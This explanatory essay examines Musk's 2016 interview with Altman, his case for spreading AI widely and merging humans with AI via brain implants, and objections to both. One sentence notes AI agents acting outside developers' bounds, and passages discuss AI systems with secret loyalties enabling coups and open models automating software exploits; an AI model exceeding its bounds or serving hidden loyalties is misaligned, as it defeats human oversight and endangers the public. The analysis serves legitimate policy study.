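# Sam Altman's 2016 interview with Elon Musk for Y Combinator's "How to Build the Future"

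## The interview and its setting in 2016

On 15 September 2016 Y Combinator, an American firm that funds and advises start-ups, published an interview as a video, a podcast and a written transcript. In it, Sam Altman asked Elon Musk about the future and what people should work on. The video's YouTube page, Y Combinator's *Elon Musk : How to Build the Future* (2016), shows more than two million views. Most of the conversation is about Musk's career, rockets and car factories. They discuss artificial intelligence for a little under five minutes, and Musk makes two linked proposals: to spread AI so widely that no small group controls it, and to connect people to it through a fast interface with the brain.

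When Altman interviewed Musk, the two were co-chairs of OpenAI, the AI laboratory they had founded with a group of researchers nine months earlier. Musk later left, founded a rival company and sued, so the interview is now also a record of what the two men were willing to say in public while they still worked together.

### The two chairmen and their laboratory

Musk ran the electric-car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, and had earlier co-founded PayPal. Altman had led Y Combinator since 2014. Two days before the interview appeared, he changed his title to president of YC Group, which comprised the start-up programme, an investment fund, an online course and a research arm. Altman's *YC Changes* (2016), the post announcing this, also lists OpenAI among the four groups that the research arm supported. Altman was therefore interviewing his OpenAI co-chairman partly about a project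 that his own firm backed.

The interview was part of a video series that Altman launched with a post titled *How to Build the Future* (2016). He promised conversations with people who had built successful companies, so that viewers could learn to do the same, and named Bill Gates, Peter Thiel and Mark Zuckerberg among the guests. Musk's episode was the third, according to a reader's comment on Biswal's Product Hunt listing, *How To Build the Future*. The format was friendly, and Altman did not cross-examine his guests.

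OpenAI was small and new. In its founding announcement of 11 December 2015, OpenAI (2015) described itself as a non-profit research company that would advance digital intelligence to benefit humanity as a whole, with no need to earn a return. The version now on OpenAI's site says that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible", but a copy of the press release from the same day, in Conn's *OpenAI Announced* (2015), has "as is possible safely". The word "safely" bears on how widely the founders meant AI to be distributed.

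Musk, Altman, Thiel and other backers had committed $1 billion to OpenAI, which expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the first few years. The tax filings in ProPublica's *Openai Inc* show that OpenAI spent only $11.2 million in 2016, including $1.9 million in pay for its research director, Ilya Sutskever. It took in $13.8 million that year, about 1.4 per cent of the amount committed. Musk and Altman sat on the board without pay. Altman says in the interview that OpenAI has close to 40 people, which is plausible, since OpenAI's later post *Team update* gives 45.

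Musk describes OpenAI in the interview as a 501(c)(3), the American tax code's category for charities, but it did not yet have that tax exemption. OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), a filing with California's attorney general, shows that OpenAI incorporated in Delaware on 8 December 2015, applied for the exemption on 1 September 2016 and received it on 3 November, seven weeks after the interview came out. Its certificate of incorporation already bound it to charitable purposes and stated that it would "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". OpenAI went further in its tax application, saying it did not plan to take part in developing commercial products or enter joint ventures with for-profit companies, according to the Associated Press report *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*, carried by ABC News.

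### The conversation in order

The two men talked above the floor of Tesla's factory in Fremont, California, according to Pressman's *Tesla CEO Elon Musk* (2016). The official transcript, Altman's *Elon Musk on How to Build the Future* (2016), follows the podcast, which begins with a host speaking for 18 seconds, so its timestamps are about 18 seconds later than the video's.

| Podcast time | Subject | Length |
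|---|---|---|
| 0:18 | What a 22-year-old should work on | 2 min 47 s |
| 3:05 | Musk's student years, PhDs, how to be useful | 3 min 1 s |
| 6:06 | Starting SpaceX, risk and fear | 3 min 53 s |
| 9:59 | A colony on Mars | 1 min 20 s |
| 11:19 | A good future with AI, and the brain interface | 3 min 51 s |
| 15:10 | How OpenAI is doing | 1 min 2 s |
| 16:12 | Musk's working week and the Tesla factory | 3 min 39 s |
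| 19:51 | Video games (podcast only) | 1 min 31 s |

Altman opens by recalling that Musk, when young, had picked out five problems as the most important to work on, and asks what the five would be for a 22-year-old today. Musk first plays the question down, saying that a small game or a better way to share photos is worth making if it does a little good for many people. He then names three problems. He calls AI "probably the single biggest item in the near term" because it will affect humanity so much and could go wrong. He says genetics "might be the second most important" because it could make it possible to cure inherited disease and prevent dementia. The third is a high-bandwidth interface to the brain, meaning one that can carry a lot of information per second.

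Musk's own list as a student, about 25 years earlier, had been life on other planets, sustainable energy, the internet, genetics and AI. Genetics and AI are also on the 2016 list, but the brain interface is new.

Altman then asks how a person should work out where they can be most useful. Musk suggests multiplying the "utility delta compared to the current state of the art" by the number of people affected. Suppose a new drug gives each of 10,000 patients 50 units of benefit beyond the best existing treatment, while a small improvement to a photo app gives a million people half a unit each. Both come to 500,000, so by Musk's rule they are equally worth doing. Because the rule counts only improvement over what already exists, if another drug already delivered 45 of those 50 units, the new one would add only 5 per patient, for a total of 50,000.

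As stated, the rule leaves out the odds of success, which Altman asks about next. The obvious fix is to multiply by the odds, so that a project with a one-in-ten chance would have to be ten times as useful as a certain one to rank equally. Musk doesn't make that calculation. He says he put SpaceX's chances below 10 per cent, that starting it was insane if the aim was the best return for the risk, and that he accepted he would probably lose everything. He hoped another company might continue the work. The rule also doesn't obviously explain why AI tops his list, because it measures improvements and much of his concern with AI is about avoiding a disaster.

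Musk is more optimistic about Mars. He is now certain that a self-sustaining colony is possible, and thinks a meaningful number of people could go in about ten years, maybe nine. In June he had given an earlier timeline, with a crewed launch in 2024 and arrival in 2025, according to the quotations in Musk Wiki's *Code Conference (2016)*. By September 2026, ten years after the interview, nobody had reached Mars.

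After discussing AI, Musk describes how he spends his time. Nearly all of it goes to SpaceX and Tesla, with half a day at OpenAI most weeks, and about 80 per cent of it is spent on engineering and design. He says his biggest realisation of the year is that the factory matters more than the car and is at least a hundred times harder to get right. Tesla's production line moves at perhaps five centimetres a second, and he is confident it can reach a metre a second, a slow walking pace.

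The press picked up Musk's comments about the factory. Electrek's *Elon Musk confident that Tesla can attain staggering 20-fold increase* (2016) appeared the same day and mentioned AI only in a list of topics. The next day, Reisinger's *Elon Musk Reveals His ‘Biggest Epiphany’ of the Year* (2016) also led with the factory.

Y Combinator gave no filming date, but an exchange about games suggests that the interview was filmed in the three weeks or so before publication. Musk asks whether Altman has tried "the new DSX", evidently a transcriber's mishearing of *Deus Ex*, and Altman says he has. The newest game in that series, *Deus Ex: Mankind Divided*, went on sale on 23 August 2016, so they filmed after that date unless Altman had an early copy. Altman also calls OpenAI "a six-month-old company", which would point to June if counted from December 2015, but he was probably speaking loosely,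 since OpenAI was more than eight months old when the game came out.

### What Musk said about AI

At 11:19 Altman asks what a positive future for AI looks like and how to get there. Musk says his answer is "not prescriptive" but "simply hopefully predictive". The best alternative he can think of, though he says somebody else may think of a better one, is the "democratization of AI technology", by which he means that no one company or small set of individuals controls advanced AI. He is concerned about misuse and theft.

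The disclaimer is hard to take at face value. Later in the same answer Musk says "we must have democratization", and he gives this as the reason that he, Altman and the others created OpenAI. He helped to found and fund an organisation to bring democratization about, so he is advocating it. The other half of the hedge, that he holds the view for want of a better one, is more believable.

He doesn't define "advanced" AI. The closest thing to a definition from that period is in the founding announcement, where OpenAI expected that AI might in the extreme case "reach human performance on virtually every intellectual task". This is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work.

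Musk adds that spreading the technology must go together with "solving the high bandwidth interface to the cortex", the thinking part of the brain. Engineers call such a device a brain–computer interface. It lets a person and a computer exchange information directly by reading signals from the brain or sending signals to it. If anyone who wants one can have one, Musk says, people in effect merge with AI, and "then we solve the control problem as well". The control problem is how to ensure that an AI more capable than people still does what people want. Musk makes this large claim in passing, and Altman asks no follow-up question throughout the passage. He puts in "Humans are so slow", "Generally it works pretty well" and "Very true", and moves on to OpenAI.

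Altman jokes that he hopes he won't regret asking on camera how OpenAI is going. Musk replies that the team is really talented and works hard. He says it has a sense of urgency that many non-profits lack, because people believe in the mission, which he describes as minimising "the risk of existential harm in the future". He ends by saying that OpenAI is always looking for great people to join. The exchange is weak evidence of how OpenAI was really doing, since one chairman was praising the organisation to the other in front of possible recruits, but it is better evidence of how they wanted outsiders to see it.

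### "Neural lace" and other slips in the record

In this interview, Musk speaks twice of a "high bandwidth interface" and once of improving "the neural link" between the cortex and a person's digital self. A separate machine transcript of the video, *Elon Musk : How to Build the Future* (2016), also has "neural link" at that point. He does not use the phrase "neural lace", which people often associate with his idea of a brain interface.

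Musk had discussed the neural lace earlier that summer, at the Code Conference, a technology-industry event in Rancho Palos Verdes, California. He said there on 1 June 2016 that he didn't love the idea of being a house cat to AI and that the best solution might be to add a digital layer to the brain. ScienceAlert reported that he used the term "neural lace" both in that talk and on Twitter, and the South China Morning Post reported that he thought the concept "quite important". *Tech CEOs Declare This the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a Reuters report carried by Fortune two days after the talk, mentioned "neural laces" in its first sentence.

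The term "neural lace" comes from the Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks, whose Culture novels are about a spacefaring civilisation of people and very powerful AIs. Nautilus' *Will This “Neural Lace” Brain Implant Help Us Compete with AI?* (2016) points to the implant in one of them, *Look to Windward*. Musk had said in June that he knew of no company making such a thing, though Charles Lieber's laboratory at Harvard had by then injected a fine electronic mesh into the brains of mice and recorded from it for at least eight months. A lace is a particular kind of implant, a mesh that grows into the tissue, whereas in September Musk said only that he wanted speed and didn't specify a device.

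The official transcript also has some plain errors that the machine version gets right. Musk's "biggest company I've had this year" should be "biggest epiphany", and "5123 nonprofit" should be 501(c)(3). The machine version has its own errors, so a reader needs both. It turns "you, me, and the rest of the team" into "Yumi and the rest of the team", and a factory two orders of magnitude harder than the car into one "towards a magnitude hotter".

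One of the errors in the official text makes a line of the AI passage meaningless. Musk doubts there that "the AI would develop all of its own right off the bat", while *Elon Musk : How to Build the Future* has "a will of its own". The corrected line makes clear that the danger he puts first is a person who uses a powerful AI badly, or who steals it from someone who would have used it well.

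## Musk's argument for spreading AI widely

Musk makes his case for democratization in about two minutes, between 11:32 and 13:39 in Altman's transcript. It has four steps:

1. If one company or a few people control a very powerful AI, they may use it badly.
2. Even if they would use it well, somebody worse may steal it, such as an "evil dictator" or a foreign intelligence agency.
3. So the technology should be widely available.
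4. OpenAI exists to spread it.

Even a trustworthy owner isn't enough to prevent misuse if a thief can take the AI. Musk calls this "a very unstable situation".

Musk names no company in the interview, but he did in private. In February 2016 he told Greg Brockman, a co-founder who was hiring OpenAI's researchers, that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". DeepMind is the London AI laboratory that Google bought in 2014, and Musk thought it had a "one mind to rule the world philosophy". The message suggests that his fear of concentrated AI was sincere. It appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of correspondence released through Musk's lawsuit and OpenAI's own posts.

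### Misuse, theft and badly chosen goals

The risks of misuse and theft are reasons to worry about a few people controlling AI, but they don't show that spreading it widely is better. If everyone already has powerful AI, a dictator gains no advantage by stealing it, but he and every other dictator still have it. Musk must therefore also assume that powerful AI is less dangerous when many people have it. He doesn't defend this assumption in the interview, and most of the objections to his argument are about it.

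Fear of theft can also lead to the opposite policy of publishing less and guarding more. In July 2017 Musk sent Brockman and Ilya Sutskever a news story about China's plans for AI, commenting that the Chinese would do whatever it took to obtain OpenAI's work and that this was "maybe another reason to change course". Brockman agreed. He proposed that OpenAI stay a research non-profit until the end of the year, become a for-profit that also made hardware in 2018, and at some point turn into a government project. In the released text, neither man suggested publishing more to leave nothing to steal.

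In the interview Musk worries more about people who use AI badly than about an AI with a will of its own "right off the bat". He had made a similar point, with a different emphasis, in Werner Herzog's documentary *Lo and Behold*, released that August. In a clip that Fortune published, Musk says the biggest risk is that an AI will follow the will of the people who set its "utility function", the quantity it tries to maximise. If they haven't thought the goal through, the result could be bad even if they meant well. His example is a hedge fund that tells its AI only to maximise the value of its portfolio, so the AI bets against consumer companies, buys shares in defence companies and starts a war.

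Musk's argument in the September interview covers people with bad intentions but leaves out well-meaning people who give an AI careless instructions. Nobody at that hedge fund is a dictator or a thief, and spreading AI more widely would not help, because more funds would then have the chance to set a goal badly. By saying "right off the bat", Musk also allows that an AI might act on its own later, a risk he expects to deal with by merging people with AI.

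### Five things that "democratization" can mean

Musk defines democratization in terms of who controls advanced AI, but a minute later he says "make it widely available", which is a different aim. In *Democratising AI*, Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) distinguish four meanings of the word: spreading the use of AI, its development, its profits or its governance. They warn against treating democratization as a synonym for access. For Musk's argument, it helps to split development into publishing methods and releasing trained models, because a developer can do either without the other. Releasing a trained model means releasing its weights, the numbers a computer needs to run it.

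AI can be spread widely in some of these five senses but not in others. One example is a closed model that a billion people use through a company's app. Another is an open model that anyone may download but only a few can afford to run many copies of.

| What is shared | Closed model with a billion users | Open model that few can run at scale |
|---|---|---|
| Science (how to build it) | Only what the company publishes | Often a good part, but not always |
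| Weights | No | Yes |
| Use | Yes, on the company's terms | Yes, in small amounts |
| Benefits | Users gain and the company keeps the profit | Users gain, and owners of large computers gain most |
| Control | No | In part |

The closed model is widely available, but it fails Musk's definition because one company can alter it, watch how people use it or switch it off. The open model does better. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) that people can run open models privately, and that their makers can't change them or take them away. But running a model costs money, so a rich owner can do far more with it even when everyone has the same one. In AISI's tests, one long simulated cyberattack by GLM-5.2, a leading open model from China, cost about $46. Many people could pay for one run, but a million runs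 at that price would cost $46 million.

The founders' private plans were mostly about sharing the use and benefits of AI. In June 2015 Altman proposed to Musk that a foundation should own the technology and use it "for the good of the world". Where it wasn't obvious what that meant, five people would decide, and he suggested himself, Musk, Bill Gates, Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. Musk replied "Agree on all". Under this plan, OpenAI would have spread the use of AI but left the final say over it to a small set of individuals. In 2017 the founders fell out over who should have that control, and Musk later faced the same choices about openness at his own company, xAI.

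### Alexander's objection and Musk's "Yup"

Six days after OpenAI's launch, the blogger Scott Alexander argued in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) that the founders were worrying about the wrong kind of person. The journalist Steven Levy had asked Musk and Altman whether OpenAI might empower a "Dr. Evil". Alexander thought that if anyone, even Dr. Evil, could control the first superintelligent AI, that would be better news than we have a right to expect. He imagined a race between Dr. Good, who tests his AI until he is confident it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who doesn't worry about safety and wants to finish first.

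Dr. Good takes time to test his AI and Dr. Amoral doesn't, so Dr. Amoral wins a fair race. The hope was that the best researchers would join Dr. Good and give him a head start. If he publishes everything as he goes, he loses that head start and the most careless developer in the world sets the pace for everyone, because someone like Dr. Amoral can download the work, skip the tests and switch the AI on.

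This is most worrying in a hard takeoff, where AI goes from roughly human ability or below to far beyond it so fast that there is little time to react. It also matters whether advanced AI is hard to control. Alexander grants that if progress is slow and control is easy, there will be many AIs of similar ability, and OpenAI's approach will make the most sense.

Alexander also attacks Musk's fear of misuse directly. If a company gains power gradually through its AI, he argues, the government will notice and step in, as it threatened to do with Microsoft. If the company gains power too quickly for that, the world is in a hard takeoff, where handing out the research is dangerous. Openness doesn't help in either case. But this argument relies on the government to restrain whoever has the AI, so it doesn't address misuse by someone who runs the government.

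In *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2016) answered that the first human-level AI would need large-scale computing. Dr. Amoral would then need an enormous computer as well as the downloaded plans. This is a fair reply about amateurs, but not about a careless company or government that already has such a computer.

Musk knew of the objection well before the interview. On 2 January 2016 someone whose name is redacted in *OpenAI Email Archives* emailed him about it. The sender had seen Musk, Altman and others praise open-source AI in interviews, and hoped Musk realised that it wouldn't "magically solve the safety problem". The sender said there were good arguments that it was "actually very dangerous", linked to Alexander's article and asked for Musk's counter-arguments.

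Musk forwarded the letter to Altman, Sutskever and Brockman that morning, and Sutskever replied within the hour. He fairly summarized the article's argument that if there is a hard takeoff, and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, then open-sourcing everything helps an unscrupulous person with an overwhelming amount of hardware. He didn't dispute it, and thought OpenAI should "start being less open" as it came nearer to building AI. He said the "Open" in OpenAI meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it was built, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He thought sharing everything was still right in the short and possibly the medium term, "for recruitment purposes". Musk answered "Yup" five minutes later.

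Musk's one-word answer is weak evidence of what he thought about each of these points. Still, he had asked his colleagues about a serious objection to their plan, received a reply that accepted much of the objection, and agreed with that reply. In September he told viewers that AI must be widely available and gave no hint that OpenAI might become less open as it neared its goal. The two statements are compatible if "available" means that people can use the finished AI, but a viewer who took him to mean open research would have been misled.

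OpenAI had partly disclosed this reservation. Andrej Karpathy, one of its first researchers, told Fan (2015) in *Inside OpenAI* that the laboratory would share by default but had no obligation to share everything, and that "in that sense the name of the company is a misnomer".

### Can many AIs keep a bad one in check?

When Levy asked about Dr. Evil, Altman answered that most people are good and together they contain the bad ones. He argued that many AIs would likewise stop the occasional bad actor, whereas nothing could counteract a single AI vastly more powerful than the rest. Musk's argument depends on this premise.

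Brockman put the argument more carefully in March 2016, when a fact checker for *Wired* asked him whether OpenAI was giving away all its research. He drafted a reply saying that this was the best approach in the short term, but that later it might be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately. The fact checker also asked whether putting the most sophisticated AI in as many hands as possible was the best protection against a malicious AI in private hands. Brockman's draft said that many agents "with about the same capabilities" could restrain a bad actor, and added that he wouldn't claim to have all the answers. He sent both drafts to Musk, who replied "Sounds good".

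So Musk had approved a version of the argument that depended on the agents being about equally capable, but he left that condition out of the interview.

*Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2016), examines whether such a balance would work. The paper was circulating before the interview, since Krakovna (2016) cited it on 3 August in *Clopen AI*, which also noted that people working on AI safety disagreed about openness. Bostrom accepts part of Musk's case, that openness makes it less likely that a small group will monopolise the benefits of advanced AI. But he thinks it does so by making the race to develop AI closer, which is bad for safety. For example, a developer might have a working AI but need six more months to make it controllable. It could take that time and stay ahead if its lead were a year, but not if its lead were two months.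 It would also need a large lead to stay ahead while using a safety measure that made the AI run a hundred times slower.

He also doubts that AIs would protect people by checking one another. Competition among modern humans did little to protect the other human-like species that lived alongside them. Openness makes it more likely that developers will all start from the same published code, and their AIs may then share a flaw and fail together. And if some future weapon, such as an engineered microbe, is easy to use and very hard to defend against, each additional person who has it might release it.

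Bostrom describes a world in which the balance might hold. The AIs would have different goals, no AI or alliance of AIs would be strong enough to take over, and they would compete to serve people as companies compete for customers. He thinks even this balance would probably need a state strong enough to make the AIs obey the law. Musk doesn't mention such a state in the interview.

### The computing-power objection

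Even if OpenAI published everything it knew, other people would need computers to use it. In July 2017 Sutskever told Musk that OpenAI had 600 GPUs, the chips used to train AI, and estimated that Google Brain, one of Google's AI groups, had about 100,000, or roughly 170 times as many. He wanted to expand to 5,000, which would have cut the ratio to 20 to 1 if Google Brain had added no more. The new hardware would cost up to $12 million, more than OpenAI had spent on everything in 2016.

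Publishing research doesn't close a gap like this, and it can remove the one advantage a small laboratory has. If OpenAI found a method that made every chip twice as useful and kept it secret, its 600 chips would do the work of 1,200, and Google's lead would fall from about 167 to 1 to about 83 to 1. If OpenAI published the method, Google's 100,000 chips would also become twice as useful, and its lead would return to about 167 to 1.

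Karpathy, who had moved to Tesla by then, made this point to Musk in January 2018. He wrote that a laboratory that can't seriously compete with Google but keeps publishing "might in fact be making things worse", because Google can easily copy any advance and apply it at scale. Two years earlier he had told Fan that opening up research was perhaps safer than letting companies monopolise the results. Musk forwarded the 2018 message to Sutskever and Brockman with the comment "Andrej is exactly right". On this view, OpenAI's openness was helping Google, the company Musk most feared.

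The objection became much stronger in the months after the 2016 interview. Sutskever explained in June 2017 that a large cluster of chips used to let a laboratory run more experiments but not finish a single big one faster, so a university group could still compete. Researchers had only recently learned to combine hundreds of chips on one experiment, and he thought this had made the smallest competitive cluster 10 to 100 times larger.

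A world in which computing power matters most may also have advantages. Bostrom points out that many countries and companies own computers, and governments can regulate them, whereas one small team might make a decisive discovery and keep it secret. Sharing the discoveries would tie influence over AI more closely to existing wealth and political power. That may be safer than rule by whichever laboratory gets lucky, but it falls far short of giving everyone AI power. Sharing could also help a small group win if hardware is already plentiful and only one last idea is missing, because the group could add that idea to all the published work.

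### Concentrated power and open models since 2025

Musk did not explain how a small group could use AI to gain power over everyone else. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, offers an explanation. Even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to take part in a coup, though past coups have succeeded with just a few battalions. If AI replaces these people, a leader may no longer need their consent. The report describes AI systems that openly obey one person, systems with secret loyalties, and a few people with exclusive access to superhuman skill in hacking, strategy or weapons design.

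This supports Musk's fear of misuse. It also answers Alexander's claim that the government would step in, because Forethought counts heads of state and military officials among the most likely culprits. But protecting against one of Musk's two fears can make the other worse. A government might put all advanced AI development into one secure project to keep foreign spies out, and Forethought warns that this would increase the danger from the people in charge of the project.

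The report's remedy is narrower than Musk's. Under it, AI that is good at general strategy would usually be widely available. Hacking ability would go first to people who protect critical systems, and military ability would stay restricted, with several government bodies overseeing it. The rule is that no actor should be the only one with a dangerous capability. This fits Musk's definition of democratization but not his call to make the technology widely available.

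Open models have meanwhile come much closer to the best closed ones than the 2017 chip counts suggested they would. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running collection of the research group's findings, put the average lag at about three months in October 2025. In May 2026 Epoch AI put it at four months, a gap about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. For hacking, the lag was six to seven months in October 2026. AISI had measured four to seven months in July, compared with six to ten through most of 2025. The average lag may be longer than these estimates. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of eight to ten months on tests with private questions and four to six on public ones, perhaps because developers can train for a public test.

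These lags are short enough that Bostrom's worry about pausing is now practical. If a leading company stopped for his six months while the best open models kept improving at the same rate, it would end up about two months behind them on Epoch's general measure. Followers that learn partly by copying the leader might slow down too. As for concentration, a given level of ability doesn't stay exclusive for long. According to Epoch AI, models that fit on a home computer catch up with the frontier within about a year. But a few companies always have the newest models first, and if AI starts to speed up its own development, as Forethought expects it may, a lead of a few months could become enormous.

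Wide availability has also given attackers new tools. Firefox's developers publish security fixes some time before users receive them. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the open model GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it, and AISI found that the safeguards on recent open models barely hindered its tests.

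Defenders can use the same models. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during a breach involving OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* (2026). Hugging Face's chief, Clem Delangue, says that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. A critic quoted in the same article replies that attackers move faster, since a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. The Firefox result supports the critic's view, at least for software that users are slow to update.

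Since the interview, AI agents have also acted outside the bounds their developers set. Musk did not address this danger in his argument for spreading AI, but relied on the brain interface to deal with it.

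## Musk's argument for joining human brains to AI

Musk's answer to an AI with a will of its own is to make it part of the person who uses it. In Altman's transcript, he says that email, phones, computers and applications form a "digital tertiary self" and already make people "effectively superhuman". But in his view the connection between this digital self and the cortex carries very little information per second. A much faster connection would merge a person and an AI into a single "AI human symbiote". If anyone who wants this can have it, he says, nobody need worry about an evil dictator AI "because we are the AI, collectively".

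Even if Musk is right that the connection is slow, a faster one might not keep people in charge. His conclusion depends on whether a merged person would stay in control. Researchers and companies have measured the connection's speed since the interview, but nobody has been able to test that assumption about control.

### The cortex and the limbic system

Musk calls the digital self "tertiary" because he counts two layers already in the brain, the limbic system and the cortex. He associates the limbic system, a set of structures deep in the brain, with instinct. The two layers occasionally conflict, he says, but he has never met anyone who wanted to get rid of either. He expects a third layer, made of AI, to fit with them as well as they fit with each other.

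He gave a stronger version of the analogy in a November 2019 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. He said that the simple part of the brain controls the clever part, and that people put a staggering amount of thought into satisfying primitive urges. If he is right, a less capable part can direct a more capable one, and perhaps people could direct an AI in the same way.

But the cortex and limbic system evolved together, and both die if the animal dies. Natural selection favoured brains whose parts cooperated well enough to keep the animal alive. An AI has no such history with its user. A company trains it, and it runs in a data centre, where it can keep running after the user dies. The limbic system also helps determine what the cortex learns to pursue, through the brain's reward signals. A faster connection wouldn't give people the same influence over an AI. A developer would still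 have to solve the control problem by training the AI to pursue what its user wants and making sure it keeps doing so as it becomes more capable.

### How fast people think

Engineers measure bandwidth in bits per second. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Ten bits can pick out one of 1,024 possibilities, because ten such answers can combine in 2¹⁰ ways. Predictable messages carry less information. In English, a "u" after a "q" adds almost none, and a typical character carries only about one bit. A page of 1,800 characters therefore holds about 1,800 bits, which take 180 seconds to send at 10 bits per second and 9 seconds at 200.

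To get this large gain, the writer would also have to think of the page in nine seconds. At five characters to a word, 200 bits per second comes to 2,400 words a minute, 15 times the recommended pace for narrating a presentation.

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, give reasons to doubt that anyone could do it. The two neuroscientists compared measurements of human performance on tasks from typing to the video game StarCraft, and concluded that people work at about 10 bits per second. A fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second, which is about 10 bits if each character counts as one bit. The estimates in their survey range from about 5 to 50, so 10 is a rough guide, not a fixed limit. The rate for speech is 13 bits per second when characters are counted the same way, but 39 in a study of 17 languages.

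Musk thinks the body limits how fast people can communicate with computers. In a 2018 remark that Zheng and Meister quote, he said, "You just can't communicate through your fingers. It's just too slow." Zheng and Meister tested this idea by looking at feats that depend little on muscles. In blindfolded speedcubing, a player studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so memorizing one means taking in 65 bits. A recent record holder memorized the cube in 5.5 seconds, or about 12 bits per second. A memory champion who learned the order of a pack of cards in 12.74 seconds took in about 18 bits per second. If slow fingers were the limit, these rates should have been much higher. Zheng and Meister suggest that Musk use a telephone instead of an implant, because they predict that even with an implant he would communicate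 with a computer at about 10 bits per second.

Musk's argument also depends on which way the information is going. The light-sensitive cone cells in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second, and the brain discards nearly all of it. Bostrom had made a similar point in *Superintelligence* (2014), which Musk recommended on Twitter that year. The eyes already send the brain a great deal of data, and a large part of the brain is devoted to making sense of it. Sending more would do little good unless that processing improved too. Musk's argument is stronger for output, where people are slow, but only if they have more to say than they can currently express.

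The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that Zheng and Meister had left out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip. Counting them would give "a vastly higher bit rate", he said, though he called their argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks. He and Andrew Pruszynski later published a reply, *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second* (2025). The objection to the figure of 10 bits per second is fair, but it gives Musk's argument little support, because people don't use their balance reflexes to tell an AI what they want.

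Another reply came from Matt Angle of Paradromics, a company that makes a rival to Musk's implant. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Angle accepts a figure of 10 to 50 bits per second for behaviour but still defends fast implants. He argues that an implant has to record a lot of brain activity to find a few bits of intention, just as a police camera has to photograph a number plate at high resolution to capture a few characters. He adds that people want to see and move for themselves, and that telling a robot to play golf is less fun than playing. These are good reasons for a paralysed person to want a fast implant, but they don't show that one would help people keep up with AI. Angle has a commercial interest in saying that it would, yet he thinks the low figure undercuts stories of transcendence through brain interfaces.

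Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, is more open to Musk's argument. All the existing measurements come from people acting through their natural bodies, so a faster stream of thought might exist that nobody has yet observed. But recording it would not be enough to speed up communication, because several words may be active in the brain at once when the person means to say only one of them, or none. The person still has to choose and confirm the message, which limits the speed however many electrodes the implant has. Software can save time by predicting the choice, but more prediction leaves less of the decision to the person.

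### What the implants have achieved

Vance writes in *The Merge*, a magazine profile of Neuralink's first patient, that Musk founded the implant company in 2016. The Wall Street Journal revealed the company's existence in March 2017 and reported that it had registered in California in July 2016. If so, Musk already had a company working on the brain interface when he told Altman's viewers that September how important the problem was, but he didn't mention the company.

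Neuralink's device sits in the skull and is about the size of a coin. A robot sews fine threads carrying electrodes into the motor cortex, which controls movement, and software turns the signals the electrodes pick up into commands for a computer. Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed from the neck down, became the first person to receive one on 28 January 2024. Before that, he tapped a screen with a stick held in his mouth. With the implant, he moves a cursor by thinking about where it should go.

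Neuralink measures Arbaugh's speed with a game in which the player clicks on target squares in a grid. A correct choice among 1,024 squares would carry 10 bits, so one a second would be 10 bits per second. Arbaugh reached about 8 and then, in early June 2024, 9.51, with only 15 per cent of the electrodes working, according to ElonX's *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?*, a page on a fan site. An able-bodied person with a mouse manages 8 to 10. Arbaugh's result is remarkable for someone who can't move his hands, but it is only a start for Musk's larger purpose, because it matches the speed of fingers, which Musk called too slow.

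Implants that produce text have been slower than a good typist. Zheng and Meister cite a 2023 implant that decoded attempted speech at up to 62 words a minute, or about 5 bits per second. At that rate, the 1,800-character page would take nearly six minutes.

The number of users has grown more slowly than Musk hoped. In January 2025 three people had the implant and he planned 20 to 30 more that year, according to Fortune's *Musk says Neuralink implanted third patient with brain device* (2025). Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) reported that Neuralink had 21 participants a year later, about 18 more. Seven of them had surgery in London between October and December 2025, according to UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *Seven patients now participating in Neuralink trial*. By November 2026 the company put the total at "30+", according to Silverman's *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves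 Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*.

All of this is medical research that tests whether the implant is safe and helps people with paralysis or impaired speech use computers. In late November 2026, the American medicines regulator, the FDA, allowed Neuralink to begin a pivotal trial, the kind a company needs before it can ask to sell a device. Dent (2026) reported in *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* that the trial is for people with ALS, a disease that progressively destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. The FDA has not approved the implant, and the trial won't show whether a healthy person would benefit from one.

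Paradromics has reported a much higher speed. *Information transfer rate exceeds 200 bits/second* (Perkins, Trumpis and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's result as preclinical, meaning it doesn't come from human patients. The test animals were sheep, according to Live in the Future. The researchers played tones and recorded the brain's response, and a neural network worked out which tones the animal had heard. The delay was 56 milliseconds, according to *SONIC*, the company's preprint on the test.

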